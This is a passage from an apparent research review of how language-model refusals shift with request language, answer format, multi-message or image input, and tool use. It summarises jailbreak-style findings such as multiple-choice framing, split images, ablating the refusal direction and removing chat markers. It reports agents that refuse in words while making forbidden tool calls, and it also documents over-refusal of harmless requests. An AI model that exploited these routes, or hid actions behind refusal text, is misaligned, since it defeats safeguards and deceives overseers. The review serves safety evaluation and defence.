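Some of that disagreement would probably appear between any two sets of terms, local or not. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing each template with only one filling missed about half of the templates that some filling could break. Researchers would need to compare local terms with a second set of generic ones to show how much locality contributes. Testers should vary the specific terms in each language, and local names are a sensible choice because real users will write them.

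Localization can also change how serious a request is. MSafeTemp gives every version the harm label of its English seed, but a local group or slur may make a version more harmful than its seed. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge this and leave relabelling for later work.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether refusal training in English protects other languages too, which would save developers a great deal of work. They used two Llama 3.1 models. Other developers had already edited the models' weights to remove refusals, so nearly all the refusals measured would come from the new training. The researchers trained the models with DPO on 2,889 pairs per language, each made up of a refusal and an unsafe answer to the same harmful request, and tested them on 1,400 requests per language. In the table, "higher" means English, German, Italian,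 French, Spanish and Portuguese, and "lower" means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | 8B: higher / lower | 70B: higher / lower |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% / 59.0% | 67.2% / 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.2% / 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.6% / 3.9% | 0.6% / 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 2.9% |
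| All twelve languages | 1.1% / 6.0% | 0.2% / 0.8% |

English training transferred well in both models. In the larger model, it removed most unsafe answers in the six lower-resource languages, but the rate of unsafe answers in Slovenian was still 19.8%. Training on all twelve languages reduced that rate to 1.5%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough and that the balanced mixture worked best for both models. The 70B results support these conclusions, but the 8B results don't, because English-only training left fewer unsafe answers than the balanced mixture, both in the lower-resource languages and on average over all twelve languages (2.5% against 3.5%). The balanced mixture also contained twelve times as many examples, so its advantage in the 70B model may come partly from the amount of data.

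They also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. Across the twelve test languages, the English-trained version gave unsafe answers 2.5% of the time on average, and the Latvian-trained version 20.8%. Even in Latvian, the English-trained version had a slightly lower unsafe rate, 6.2% against 8.1%. Training transferred better between closely related languages. After training on Slovak, 4.6% of Czech answers were unsafe, compared with 23.9% after training on Latvian.

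The 8B model had good results after English training, but it often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal to a Czech request is safe, but someone who reads only Czech won't understand it, and a harmless question may get an English answer too.

Safety training in some languages may also protect others. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 44 languages and tested on 60, so at least 16 test languages had no safety examples in the training data. They report that unsafe compliance fell almost as much in the untrained languages as in the trained ones. This is encouraging for languages that no safety dataset covers, but the same pipeline built the training and test prompts, so even the prompts in untrained languages had the same style as the training prompts.

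The training clearly reduced compliance with requests like those in MSafeTemp, but its benefit on prompts from outside the pipeline was small or mixed. On one set of human-annotated adversarial prompts in eight languages, the four instruction-tuned models already gave unsafe answers to only 0.5–2.1% of prompts, and SFT followed by DPO reduced this to 0.1–0.5%. On a separate multilingual test of toxic text, two models improved and the other two got worse, with Llama-3.1-8B's score rising from 4.4% to 6.1%. The effect on harmless requests also varied. Over-refusal on the WildGuard twins fell from 7.4% to 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 3.1% to 13.7% for Olmo-3-7B.

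Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used a different method that needs no written refusals. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example, together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student is the same model, but it receives only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to treat a Bengali request as it would the English one. The method can only transfer what the model already does well in English.

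Qin and colleagues trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on Deng and colleagues' requests in all ten languages. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two languages not in the training data. The rates include nonsensical answers, though Qin and colleagues say these were negligible for this model.

| Training | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 39.4% |
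| Ordinary SFT | 50.8% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Self-distillation | 4.1% | 5.1% |

All three methods worked about equally well in Javanese, but only self-distillation worked in Swahili. A developer who tested transfer only in Javanese would therefore have concluded that ordinary DPO was sufficient. Self-distillation left the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test unchanged at 48.2%, while SFT reduced it to 17.7%. A knowledge test doesn't measure over-refusal, because its questions give the model little reason to refuse.

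### What safety training costs other speakers

A safety fix can also make answers to harmless questions worse, and the loss may not be equal across languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured it by comparing four open models with versions whose refusals had been removed. They sent both versions 300 harmless but alarming-sounding requests in each of six languages, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. They define the safety cost in language L as

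Cost(L) = P(the version without refusals gives the more helpful answer | L)

and compare it with the cost in English. Using the same model with and without refusals helps to separate the effect of safety training from the fact that a model may simply write worse Thai than English.

For Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. The differences were smaller for Llama-3.3-70B. Many of the non-English results showed both a larger loss of helpfulness and a smaller gain in safety. Refusals explained most of the lost helpfulness on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the safety-trained models refused barely more often than their counterparts, and the loss came mainly from answers with less practical detail and narrower coverage.

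Yoon and colleagues summarize their results as a consistently greater loss of usefulness for non-English users, but their fourth model, Qwen3-32B, shows the opposite. Its loss was 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese and between 44% and 47% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. They attribute the smaller losses to safety training that hardly took effect in those languages, which means the answers were more useful because the protection was weaker.

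They supported this explanation by training two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then giving one version 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so the English safety data affected English speakers most. The experiment also helps answer the objection that editing out refusals may have damaged the models in other ways, since neither version was edited like this.

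Small differences in these figures are unreliable. With 300 requests, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the gap between English and Chinese for Qwen3-32B could easily be due to chance. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the automatic judge on which answer was better in 88–93% of the cases where neither called a tie.

### How measurement can create or hide a gap

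Translation, comprehension and judging all tend to be worst in low-resource languages, where researchers most want to measure safety. Errors in any of the three can make a measured safety gap look larger or smaller than it is.

| Source of error | Gap looks too large when | Gap looks too small when |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | the translator drops a word that would have triggered a refusal | the request becomes vague or harmless |
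| Comprehension | testers count confused answers as unsafe | testers count confused answers as safe |
| Judging | the judge misses refusals in that language | the judge misses harmful content in that language |

Human translators reduce the first problem. Having native speakers write new requests avoids translation but creates another difficulty, as a benchmark for four Nigerian languages shows. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) wrote 14 harmful requests per language for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

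These figures are weak evidence about the effect of language. The English requests were blunt, while the others used culturally familiar framings such as folklore or a historical drama, so the comparison changes framing and language together. The program that detected refusals looked mainly for English phrases, so it could count a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The samples are also tiny. Five refusals in 14 requests, roughly the Igala result, are compatible with a true refusal rate from 16% to 61%. Faruna does document a harmful answer in each of the four languages, which shows that such failures occur but not how often.

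How well a model understands the language affects the reported rates most, because researchers count confused answers in opposite ways. Yong and colleagues left unclear answers out of the unsafe rate, while Qin and colleagues counted invalid ones as successful attacks. After self-distillation, Qwen3-8B's reported attack success rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8%. Invalid answers made up 57.1 points of that 63.8% and unsafe answers made up 6.7, so the rate would be 6.7% by Yong and colleagues' rule. By Qin and colleagues' rule, GPT-4's 2023 rate in Hmong would have been 95.4% instead of 28.9%. Testers should therefore publish the unsafe, refused and invalid shares separately for each language.

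Tests can also avoid the problem of weak writing by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made replies. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) used this method to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, in six models and 38 languages. They compared a reply that agreed with the user with one that didn't. The models favoured agreement more in the five languages with the least training data than in high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points. Poor writing can't explain that gap, but poor reading could. Sycophancy is also a different behaviour from answering harmful requests.

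Judging errors can also favour one model over another. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request. A judge that looks for English phrases would recognise those refusals but miss the refusals of a model that answers in the user's language. The second model would then look less safe, even though its answers are more helpful to the user.

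Many researchers translate the answers into English before judging them, as Deng and colleagues did. Their automatic judge agreed well with human labellers (kappa of 0.86), but both read the same machine translations, so neither could see harmful details lost in translation. Speakers of the language could find such errors by reading a sample of the original answers.

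## Output format, conversation structure and tool calls

A request can reach the model in a different form even if its wording and language stay the same. Users can present it in other ways, such as spreading it over several messages or putting it in an image. They can also ask for a different kind of answer, such as a multiple-choice selection, a completed template or a program. Developers can give the model tools so that it carries out the request instead of describing how to do it.

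Changing the presentation or answer format is a form shift as long as the person still wants the same thing. Giving a model tools can also change the consequences. A person has to act on a harmful answer before it does damage, but a tool call can move money or expose patient records as soon as the surrounding software runs it. The request may change too. Someone who wants a fraudulent transfer made would not be satisfied by an explanation of how to make one, so the two requests fail the working test of sameness.

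### Multiple choice, forms and code

Early studies of answer format compared open questions with multiple choice. *Fake Alignment* (2023) found that every model it tested was nearly perfect on open safety questions, but some did poorly when they had to pick the safe answer from a list. Those same models were good at multiple-choice tests of other subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo did well in both formats and got 96% of the multiple-choice questions right. Fine-tuning on the questions and their correct answers barely helped, changing multiple-choice results by 12% and −4%. *SG-Bench* (2024) included the comparison in a benchmark that tests the same model on harmful requests, multiple-choice questions and safety judgments, and varies the system prompt and the use of worked examples.

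These comparisons mix the ability to recognize a safe answer with the ability to give one. A model that picks the wrong option has failed to recognize the safest answer, but that doesn't show it would help someone do harm.

*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models still refuse harmful requests posed as multiple-choice questions with no safe option. The researchers wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English and sent them to 14 models, first as open questions and then in multiple-choice formats. Their stricter measure counts only answers that contain concrete harmful steps or details. By that measure, the average unsafe rate in Chinese was 4.7% for open questions and 53.4% for one of the multiple-choice formats. In English, the same change of format raised it from 5.0% to 51.7%.

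Rates varied widely between models. By a looser measure, which also counts answers that only endorse a harmful option, the highest English rate in any format was 4.3% for GPT-5, 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 34.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 96.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rates also depended on the source of the questions. GPT-5's highest rate was 1.7% on the Chinese questions written by people and 82.7% on a set written by a language model, so a developer who tested only the first set would have thought the model almost immune.

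The multiple-choice layout alone did not cause these failures. When Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question but replaced the options with harmless ones, the strict unsafe rate in four models fell from 26.7–71.0% to 2.0% or less. Harmful options also add content that the open question lacks, so comparing the multiple-choice and open versions can't show how much the answer format contributes.

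Adding an option to refuse helped most of the models tested. In English, it reduced the looser unsafe rate from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option 2.0% of the time, and its unsafe rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse such questions. Training it first on refusals alone made it refuse harmless multiple-choice questions as well. They then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. The unsafe rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to 0%, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. Zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. As in the past-tense experiment, the new questions had the same form as the training questions, so the result is an internal validation.

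Software often requires answers in JSON, a text format with named fields, and a schema specifies which fields an answer must contain. Enforcing a schema does not always make models less safe. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders, both with and without an enforced schema. With the schema, the share of orders they unsafely accepted fell from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma-2-2B, and hardly changed for two larger models. The study measured mistakes in handling orders, not compliance with requests for fraud or malware, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

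A required field can still cause problems when the model has nothing acceptable to put in it. *PhantomFill* (2026) studied fields that a model could not fill honestly. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus mostly avoided inventing an answer by breaking the format, writing prose where the schema required JSON in 40 of 40 and 39 of 53 trials, respectively. The only configuration that never invented an answer and never broke the format combined a leading model with a schema that allowed the model to decline. This matches the result for the refusal option in multiple choice, although the failure here is dishonesty, not harmful help. Testers who find unsafe answers in a structured format should check whether the format allows a refusal before they blame the model's training.

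*SpecCloak* (2026) presented requests for harmful code to five models as engineering specifications. The models refused less often, but their other outputs included fragments and degenerate text as well as code. Counting every non-refusal as harmful code would have overstated how often the models produced it.

### Several messages and text in images

Broomfield and colleagues tested whether it matters if a user sends an instruction in one message or spreads the same text over several. They used 4,136 harmful instructions based on AdvBench and eight models from the GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. The instructions also asked for the answer in Welsh, Tamil or a simple cipher, so every test also changed the answer format.

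Spreading a request over several messages did not consistently weaken these models' refusals. On average, the unsafe rate was 21.0% with one message and 24.1% with several, but the effect varied widely with the model and the output format. For a preview version of GPT-4, using several messages cut the unsafe rate from 58% to 4% when the answer had to be in Welsh, but raised it from 42% to 48% for the cipher. Broomfield and colleagues list separate results for five models. With several messages, all five were safer in Welsh and four were safer in Tamil, while the results for the cipher were mixed.

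The researchers also counted failures that occurred in only one structure. Of the requests that got an unsafe answer from Claude 3 Opus in either structure, 41.7% failed only with several messages and 8.3% only with one. A test that used only single messages would have missed the first group. Because a model's answers vary, two runs with the same structure would probably also differ in some failures, but random variation alone would not produce five times as many in one structure as in the other.

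In a second experiment, Broomfield and colleagues wrote 500 harmful instructions and sent each one as plain text, as an image of the text, and as text split across several images. The table gives the unsafe rates in English and excludes the versions that used colour changes or ciphers.

| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
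| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Five of the six models were much less safe with at least one kind of image than with text, but the kind varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared completely safe with one image but failed on a quarter of the requests with several. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst with one image. GPT-4o mini's failure rates may be low because it had trouble reading the images, and the scorer counted those responses as safe. All six models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The variation between formats is more useful, because it shows that testers can't use one image format to represent all of them.

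Unfamiliar structures also cause wrongful refusals. Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests that the researchers had put into images in similar ways.

### Rewriting requests into plain English

Because most models were safest with plain text, Broomfield and colleagues built a component that converts other inputs into plain text. The component has a model restate the request as a plain English instruction, without answering it, then sends the restatement to the protected model. If the protected model refuses, the user gets the refusal; otherwise, it answers the original request as usual.

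They tested the component with GPT-4o in both roles, on the two kinds of image prompt that had most often led the model to give unsafe answers.

| System | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting component | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter | 7% | 42% |

The method greatly reduces unsafe answers and affects harmless requests much less than NeMo Guardrails does. The harmless test had 90 requests in each of two image formats, so the rise from 13% to 17% is about seven prompts and could be larger or smaller in a bigger sample.

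The design only extends the refusals a model already has in plain English, so it can't catch a request that the model would answer in plain English. It also depends on the rewriting model understanding the original and keeping its intent. Broomfield and colleagues chose the two test sets because GPT-4o did badly on them, and the component was designed for unusual structures like these. Its performance on translations, rewordings and other models needs separate tests.

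### Refusing in words while making the call

A tool is a function that a model can use, such as one that searches patient records. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that names the function and supplies its inputs. The surrounding software then runs the function. A model set up this way is often called an agent.

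An agent can both write text and make tool calls, so a tester who reads only the text may miss what the agent did. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often the two conflict. They tested six leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Their 17,420 runs consisted of 13,533 with harmful requests and 3,887 with legitimate ones. The tools were simulated and returned invented data.

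In each run, the model could make tool calls over up to ten turns. A program checked every call against rules defining forbidden actions. Another program then searched the final message for refusal phrases and for personal data planted in the tools. The model counts as refusing in words while making the call if its final message contains a refusal phrase and no planted data, but it attempted at least one forbidden call.

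Each model ran with three system prompts, of which one was neutral, one stressed safety and one encouraged tool use. The table gives the results in that order, as percentages of the runs with harmful requests.

| Model | No forbidden call | Refusal in words and a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
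| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

Even with the safety prompt, 219 runs (about 5%) combined a refusal in words with a forbidden call, and every model had some. Most unsafe runs contained no refusal, so this mismatch is a small part of the danger for every model except GPT-5.2. But it is a serious problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading their messages. When GPT-5.2 refused in words under the tool-encouraging prompt, it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of 266 cases (79%), compared with 7% for Claude.

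In these cases the refusal comes after the call, so a model may have looked something up, seen that it was sensitive and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the lookup is already a violation. How serious the violation is depends on the tool, because refusing to repeat a medical record after reading it still gives the patient some protection, but refusing after making a bank transfer protects nobody. In most of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so many of these cases may be of the less serious kind.

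Claude's lead is also hard to interpret. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools rather than judging them better. But a safe model should also make no calls when a request is harmful. The share of legitimate tasks that each model completed with its tools would help distinguish caution from good judgment.

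The legitimate requests were a check on the rules. The rules flagged 3.8% of those runs overall, including none of Claude's and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's measured unsafe rate is probably somewhat too high.

In some runs, separate software blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software. However, with the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which personal data reached the final message after a forbidden call fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Developers can therefore prevent much of the harm from tool calls without changing the model.

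### Requests that a model refused in chat

The GAP benchmark compares a model's text with its tool calls in the same run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that refuses a request in chat will carry it out when it has tools. It uses 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a version that gives the model tools, and a version that gives it tools and pressures it to comply. Half of the sets (384) are harmful.

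Here the refusals come from the separate chat run, where Claude Opus 5 judged whether each answer was a refusal. Fixed rules determined whether each tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or lacked a required approval. The last two columns cover only the requests that a model had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, under pressure |
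|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |

The refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the rate of unsafe calls. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often. Each model was less likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat, though the difference was small for Qwen. The published rates imply that Llama made an unsafe call on about 48% of the requests it had *not* refused in chat and 23% of those it had. For Qwen, the figures are about 62% and 52%.

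The results don't show that having tools caused the whole gap, because the wording of the prompts changed too. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other prompts asked for specific ones by name. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A system prompt that stressed safety narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The study tested five open models, all small or fairly old, and recorded their tool calls without running them.

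A model that makes no tool call isn't necessarily safe either. It can still give a harmful answer, which a check of its calls alone would miss. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page that the model could fetch. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but 67.2% of all its answers were harmful, most of them given without fetching the page.

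A model that fails to understand a request may also make no tool call, which can look like a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages and found that only 2.0% of the answers without a tool call were harmful. But among such answers from Qwen2.5-3B, only about a fifth were refusals. In about three-quarters, the model had misunderstood the request or could not read the language. Tests of tool calls therefore need a separate category for confused answers, as tests in low-resource languages do.

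### When text refusals carry over to calls

Most refusal training teaches a model what to write, so it is useful to know whether it also stops harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the training examples contained a tool call. They then tested the models on the 296 requests, which covered different harmful behaviours.

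| Model | Harmful requests with a call, before training | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | −19.6 points |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | −54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | −61.5 points |

These three models still fetched the page for 95–99% of harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using the tool. The other four runs were less successful. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell, to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

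This is good evidence that text refusals can carry over to tool calls, but weak evidence about how often they do. Each model was trained only once, with one set of settings, and different settings might have fixed the four failures. Even the successful models made calls for roughly 28–51% of harmful requests. The tool only read web pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would stop calls that make payments or delete data. Models can also give harmful answers without calling a tool, so harm may not fall as much as the number of calls.

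Before this training, the models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their calls for harmful requests. The share ranged from 0% for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo. These cases are closer to a literal contradiction than those in the GAP benchmark, because the model wrote the refusal before it had seen the page.

### Weakened refusal signals inside the model

Several of these studies examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a prompt as a model processes it. Researchers can subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get what they call the refusal direction. The further a new request's activations lie along that direction, the stronger the refusal signal.

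Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as an ordinary chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. The refusal signal also separated harmful from harmless requests less well in the agent setting, where its AUC was 0.740, compared with 0.927 in the chatbot setting. They then added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time to see which was responsible.

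| Prompt | AUC for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| With a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| With instructions for using tools as well | 0.891 |
| With descriptions of the tools as well | 0.740 |
| Chatbot with harmless text of the same total length | 0.916 |
| Full agent prompt, tools described in plain text | 0.885 |
| Full agent prompt, tool descriptions made meaningless | 0.776 |

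The tool descriptions caused most of the drop, and prompt length explains very little of it. Developers normally write these descriptions in a structured format like JSON. The format seems to matter more than the meaning, because rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored most of the signal, while keeping the format and replacing the words with nonsense restored little. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

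Pan and colleagues also tested whether the internal change affects behaviour. They subtracted the average shift caused by the structured format from Llama's activations, without changing the prompt. At a moderate strength, this raised refusals from 5.0% to 47.5% and cut harmful calls from 95.0% to 45.0%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable.

Gupta and colleagues found a weaker signal with tools than in chat in four of their five models, all except Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring the signal to its level in the chat run removed only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models. In the fifth, Gemma, it removed 90%, mostly because Gemma stopped making calls. Of the calls the five models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than whether that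 call is safe.

The measured direction may also represent refusal poorly in some models. Removing it should make a model refuse less, but Qwen3-14B and Gemma refused *more* harmful chat requests without it. Nawal and colleagues found similar variation when they strengthened the text-refusal direction. Compared with a random change of the same size, strengthening it reduced tool calls for harmful requests by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo but increased them by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B. A weakened refusal signal probably helps explain why agents refuse less, but how much it explains clearly differs between models.

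Pan and colleagues turned their finding into a safety fix that resembles the rewriting component for images. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request with the tools described in plain text and decides whether it is safe. If it is, the agent continues with the usual structured descriptions. On 176 harmful tasks, the average refusal rate of four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The average was 45.0% with the same check but structured descriptions, so both the check and the plain text contributed. GPT-5.4 mini, however, refused more harmful tasks with the structured descriptions.

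With the fix, average accuracy on an equal mix of harmful and harmless tasks rose from 60.9% to 79.6%, but the share of harmless tasks handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%, as calculated from the published rates. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that can make payments but not for one that only looks up the weather.

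## Why refusals depend on the form of a request

There are four main explanations for why a model might refuse a request in one form but not in another, and more than one may be true of the same model.

### Four explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow requests in forms for which it has never seen a refusal. If this is right, the model should give unsafe answers in forms that it understands but that its safety training lacks, and confused answers in forms that it can't read.

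Wei and colleagues compared two models on 32 harmful requests written in a standard text encoding. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 34% of them, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear because it couldn't read the encoding. The more capable model was less safe on encoded requests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because the developers had not published their safety data and outsiders couldn't check which forms of request it lacked.

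Faruna cites an earlier multilingual study with a similar pattern: RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. But safety training sometimes carries over to forms it never included. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained refusals only in English, and the effect carried over to other European languages. Mismatched generalization can explain any failure after the fact unless researchers specify in advance which forms are too far from the training data.

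Alternatively, the model may rely on surface cues, such as alarming words. Rewordings that remove the cue should then get past its refusals more often than translations that keep it. The model should also be more likely to refuse harmless requests that contain the cue, which a gap in the safety data would not explain by itself. Claude v1.3 resisted most of the role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. It may have learned to refuse role-play prompts regardless of their content.

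Refusals can also depend on text outside the request. Chat software wraps each message in fixed markers, some of which come after the user's text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed those closing markers and left the requests unchanged. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B. Without the markers, the models may have continued the user's text instead of replying to it, which could be a simpler explanation for some of the drop.

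A third explanation is that the model internally represents the request as harmful, but this doesn't lead it to refuse. If so, its activations should still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the form where refusal fails. Testing this requires access to those activations.

Finally, the model's decisions may be unstable, so that any change of form can reverse them. Instability should cause the model to refuse some harmless requests as well as answer some harmful ones, and Zhou and colleagues found new refusals in all five models they tested on a control set of harmless requests.

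### How researchers find a refusal direction

Most tests of recognition use the refusal direction that appeared in the studies of tool calls. The full method, from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, has five steps:

1. Send the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and record its activations at each layer just after the end of each request.
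2. Average the activations for the harmful requests, and do the same for the harmless ones.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. Keep the candidate that changes refusals most on a separate set of requests while changing other behaviour little.
4. Remove the direction from the model's activations, or add it to them, while the model processes new requests.
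5. Compare how often the model refuses with and without the change.

If r is the difference between the averages and r̂ is r divided by its length, the two changes to an activation x are:

- **Removing:** x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂
- **Adding:** x′ = x + r

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2). The difference r is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (10, 5) has a refusal signal of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Removing the direction leaves (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), whose signal is zero. Adding r to the activation of a typical harmless request moves it from (2, 2) to (5, 6), the harmful average.

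Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation because changing the signal changed the behaviour. But the direction may not be the whole mechanism, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues.

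It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests, rather than on refused and answered ones. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so the difference could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

### Refusal directions in other languages

Removing the refusal direction computed from English requests also weakens refusals in other languages, which suggests that safety training does not teach a model a separate refusal mechanism for each language. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages and removed the English direction from models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. The models then complied with many more harmful requests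 in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages.

The models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages, but requests in some languages fail to trigger it. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. On a standard measure of how cleanly two groups separate, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But poor separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

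Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after a refusal direction computed from each language was removed.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
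|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
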